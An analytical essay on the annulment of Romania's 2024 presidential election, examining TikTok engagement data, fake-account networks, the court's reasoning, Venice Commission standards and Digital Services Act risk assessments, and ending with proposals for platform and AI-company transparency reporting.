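On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with almost 23 per cent of the vote. On 6 December, four days after confirming that result and two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court of Romania (2024) unanimously annulled the whole election. It acted on its own initiative, after President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services.

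An alert based on engagement would have triggered before the vote. According to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate preceded by Telegram and TikTok engagement* (2024), Georgescu's TikTok account gained 2,541 per cent more followers during November, although he posted 29 per cent fewer videos than in October. Part of the surge came from real supporters. They got more than 1,800 photos and videos from a Telegram channel with almost 8,000 subscribers at its peak, along with instructions to edit the material before posting so that platforms would not treat it as spam. DFRLab notes that such coordination is not illegal in itself.

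According to a summary of the declassified notes by VSquare, an investigative news site, about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become more active two weeks before the vote, and 797 dormant accounts had become active again. The notes also included an allegation that one man had spent about €1 million promoting Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. Influencers had taken money through an online marketplace without disclosing it, and TikTok reportedly told officials that it had failed to detect this. DFRLab wrote that the intelligence agencies had given no concrete evidence for the €1 million or for their claim that a foreign state was probably behind cyberattacks on the election.

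TikTok found much smaller networks at first. On 6 December, TikTok (2024) reported only one that focused on promoting Georgescu, which was run from Romania and had 78 accounts and 1,781 followers. TikTok later disclosed a network run from Turkey that had mainly promoted the far-right party AUR and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. By January it had banned about 27,000 accounts in that network, which had posted comments rather than videos. Somebody had paid a vendor of fake engagement for the comments, but TikTok could not say who.

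These accounts had about three followers each, but many people may still have read their comments, because a comment under a popular video can reach a large audience whoever wrote it. TikTok also announced that it had prevented almost 45 million fake likes in Romania since September. An analyst should not subtract these from Georgescu's totals, because blocked likes were never included in them and the figure covers activity across the country, not just his.

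Researchers drew opposite conclusions from ratios of likes to views. A presentation from EDMO (2025) listed three of the campaign's videos with between 655,000 and 3.1 million views, and took their 4 to 5 likes per 100 views as a sign of exceptional organic reach, although it also described coordinated accounts. DFRLab examined an account promoting Georgescu that had almost 11 likes per 100 views and considered its engagement suspicious, but left open whether the large volume of pro-Georgescu content was artificial or authentic. Neither ratio means much without figures for comparable posts by other candidates.

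The view total was the easiest number to misread. DFRLab wrote that the Telegram network had helped Georgescu "reach 1.4 billion total views on TikTok", and pointed out that Romania has 19 million people. The total is about 173 views for each of TikTok's 8.1 million Romanian users, so it cannot be a count of people. A safer version would be: "Videos with at least one of twelve hashtags that Georgescu's campaign promoted had 1.4 billion TikTok views in Romania and abroad. The total may include fake views, views of videos by his critics, and views counted more than once because a video had several of the hashtags. The total does not measure how many Romanian voters saw the videos or whether any changed their vote."

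### What anyone knew about the votes

According to the summary in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President* (Dobrescu, 2025), the court found that misuse of algorithms, unlabelled advertising and undeclared money had distorted voters' free expression and the candidates' equal chances. The court inferred an effect on voters from irregularities in the campaign, without measuring that effect or estimating how many votes the TikTok campaign had moved.

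Romania's presidency defended this approach in a November 2026 statement, reported in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report on the annulment* (Rachieru, 2026). It argued that the court did not have to quantify the campaign's impact. It also said the campaign had evidently affected the result, because Georgescu had polled at 3 per cent two weeks before the vote and then won 23 per cent. But that comparison attributes the whole rise to the irregularities. Polls may have missed some of his supporters, and others may have chosen him late because of lawful videos, friends or dislike of the main parties. The relevant comparison is with the vote he would have received in the same campaign without the undisclosed payments and fake accounts.

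A break-even calculation can also show how many votes the irregular promotion would have had to win Georgescu to put him in the run-off. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of both the second- and the third-placed candidate, and would have missed the run-off only if he had fallen behind both. The promotion would have had to win him at least 233,000 votes if those voters would otherwise have split evenly between these two rivals, and about 350,000 if they would have backed neither. That is roughly 3 to 4 per cent of TikTok's Romanian users, some of whom are too young to vote. Such an effect would be very large compared with those found in field experiments on American general elections. But Georgescu was little known, had no party and ran in a crowded field, so his voters may have been much easier to persuade.

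The race for second place was far closer, and Elena Lasconi, a liberal, qualified for the run-off by only about 2,700 votes. If Georgescu's promotion took slightly more votes from the third-placed candidate than from her, it could have decided whom he faced. This is a stronger argument than the jump in the polls that irregularities might have affected the outcome, but Dobrescu's summary of the court's reasons does not include it.

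### Later inquiries

Ernst's *French institute VIGINUM releases report on digital interference in Romania's presidential elections* reported that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, published a study in February 2025 of how the campaign had manipulated TikTok's algorithm in Georgescu's favour. That September, Romania's prosecutor general, Alex Florența, blamed a large Russian hybrid campaign. Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) described the election as influenced, while Radio Romania International's *Romania and the hybrid war* (2025) wrote that hostile parties had sought to influence the result. The second wording claims less and is easier to support, since none of these accounts says how many votes the campaign changed.

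The evidence on who paid for the Romanian influencer campaign "Balance and Quality" is mixed. In a declassified note, the Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs called the campaign identical to one that Russia had run in Ukraine. But operators copy each other, so similar methods are weak evidence of a common sponsor. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had traced payment for the campaign to the National Liberal Party, which was then in government. The party denied having paid to promote Georgescu.

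By November 2026 the official justification for the annulment no longer rested on Russia. *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale* (Nitu, 2026) reported that President Dan, who had won the rerun, said Russian influence was not the legal reason. He was answering a 436-page report in which AUR attacked the court's decision. *Administrația Prezidențială răspunde raportului AUR privind anularea alegerilor din 2024* (Pușcaș, 2026) reported that the presidency also admitted that the judges had lacked complete evidence and that electoral law had gaps in protecting the right to a defence. The presidency maintained that later checks had confirmed the court's indications. Dan's own promised report was still pending.

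### Whether the annulment was justified

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, declined to judge the Romanian case but set out general standards in its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025). Some of these standards support the court's decision. The commission considers proof of an actual effect on the result too high a hurdle, because breaches of campaign rules can seriously affect an election even though the votes they moved are hard to count. The rules would also lose their force if judges could never act on breaches. The timing also favoured acting, because removing a president after the run-off would have been much harder.

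Other standards count against the decision. The commission wants a high threshold, clearly established facts and an explanation of why the irregularities may have changed the outcome. A court that acts on its own initiative must provide this explanation itself. Classified intelligence can provide context but must not be the only basis for a decision, and success on social media does not show that a candidate broke the rules. The declassified notes let the public read the allegations but did not include proof of them.

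The commission also lists Romania among the countries whose law appears to require that irregularities more likely than not affected the result. In other countries, a possible effect is enough. On the evidence published so far, a possible effect is easy to accept, because 2,700 votes separated second and third place. A probable effect is much harder to establish, and the jump in the polls is not enough to do so. The court had good grounds to suspect illegal financing, but a weaker case for cancelling some 9.4 million people's votes.

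The annulment also had drawbacks. Lasconi, who lost her place in the run-off, accused the court of "trampling on democracy", according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). The rerun in May 2025 could not show what would have happened without the TikTok campaign, because the authorities had barred Georgescu and the rest of the field had changed. An earlier investigation into the November surge could have led to labels on paid videos or the removal of fake accounts before anybody voted, and these measures need far less certainty than an annulment.

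### What platforms have to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic risks" every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include actual or foreseeable negative effects on elections and public debate, as well as illegal content and threats to fundamental rights, public health and children. Because foreseeable effects count, a platform cannot wait for proof that a campaign has changed votes before assessing the risk.

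The assessment must cover each risk's severity and probability, and how the platform's recommendation, moderation and advertising systems contribute to it. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, including fake accounts and automated activity. The platform must then reduce the risks it finds, undergo an independent audit and publish its results, though it may leave out confidential information. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over its handling of election risks, including coordinated manipulation of its recommendations.

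Democracy Reporting International's *Manufactured Support* notes that the Commission's election guidelines list fake engagement as a risk. One of its examples is a Georgescu account that appeared on 26 November and instantly gained 15,000 followers. The account was reason for concern about the run-off, but it cannot have affected the first round, held two days earlier.

The Act does not prescribe how to measure an effect on elections, so a platform could satisfy its auditors by reporting how many accounts it deleted. It would be more useful to publish how many different people in the affected country saw a network's content, how often they saw it, and what share of the views came from recommendations. The platform could also run a test that outsiders cannot, in which it excludes suspected fake likes and comments from the signals that determine recommendations for a random sample of users.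 If those users saw much less of a candidate than other users did, the fake activity was increasing the candidate's exposure. A test like this in November 2024 could have answered the question that DFRLab had to leave open.

### What AI companies could disclose

AI companies see a different part of an operation, and their threat reports could be easier to combine with platform data. The most useful addition would be a list of the published posts that a company has matched to its model's output, with the date on which each post's engagement was counted. If publicity might help the operators, the company could share the list privately with platforms and researchers. A platform could then work out how many people saw those posts, which the AI company cannot do.

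A company's threat report should also separate what the company observed from what the operators told their clients. If the company assigns an operation a Breakout Scale category, it should say what evidence of a breakout it found. It should publish how many of the operations it found had no visible audience, because a reader who sees only a few selected cases cannot tell whether success is common.

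When a false story spreads through chatbots, analysts don't know how many users asked about it in its first days or what share of the answers repeated it. The chatbot companies have both numbers and could publish them in rounded form. That would protect users' privacy and still let analysts tell whether 200 people or 200,000 had received a false answer.
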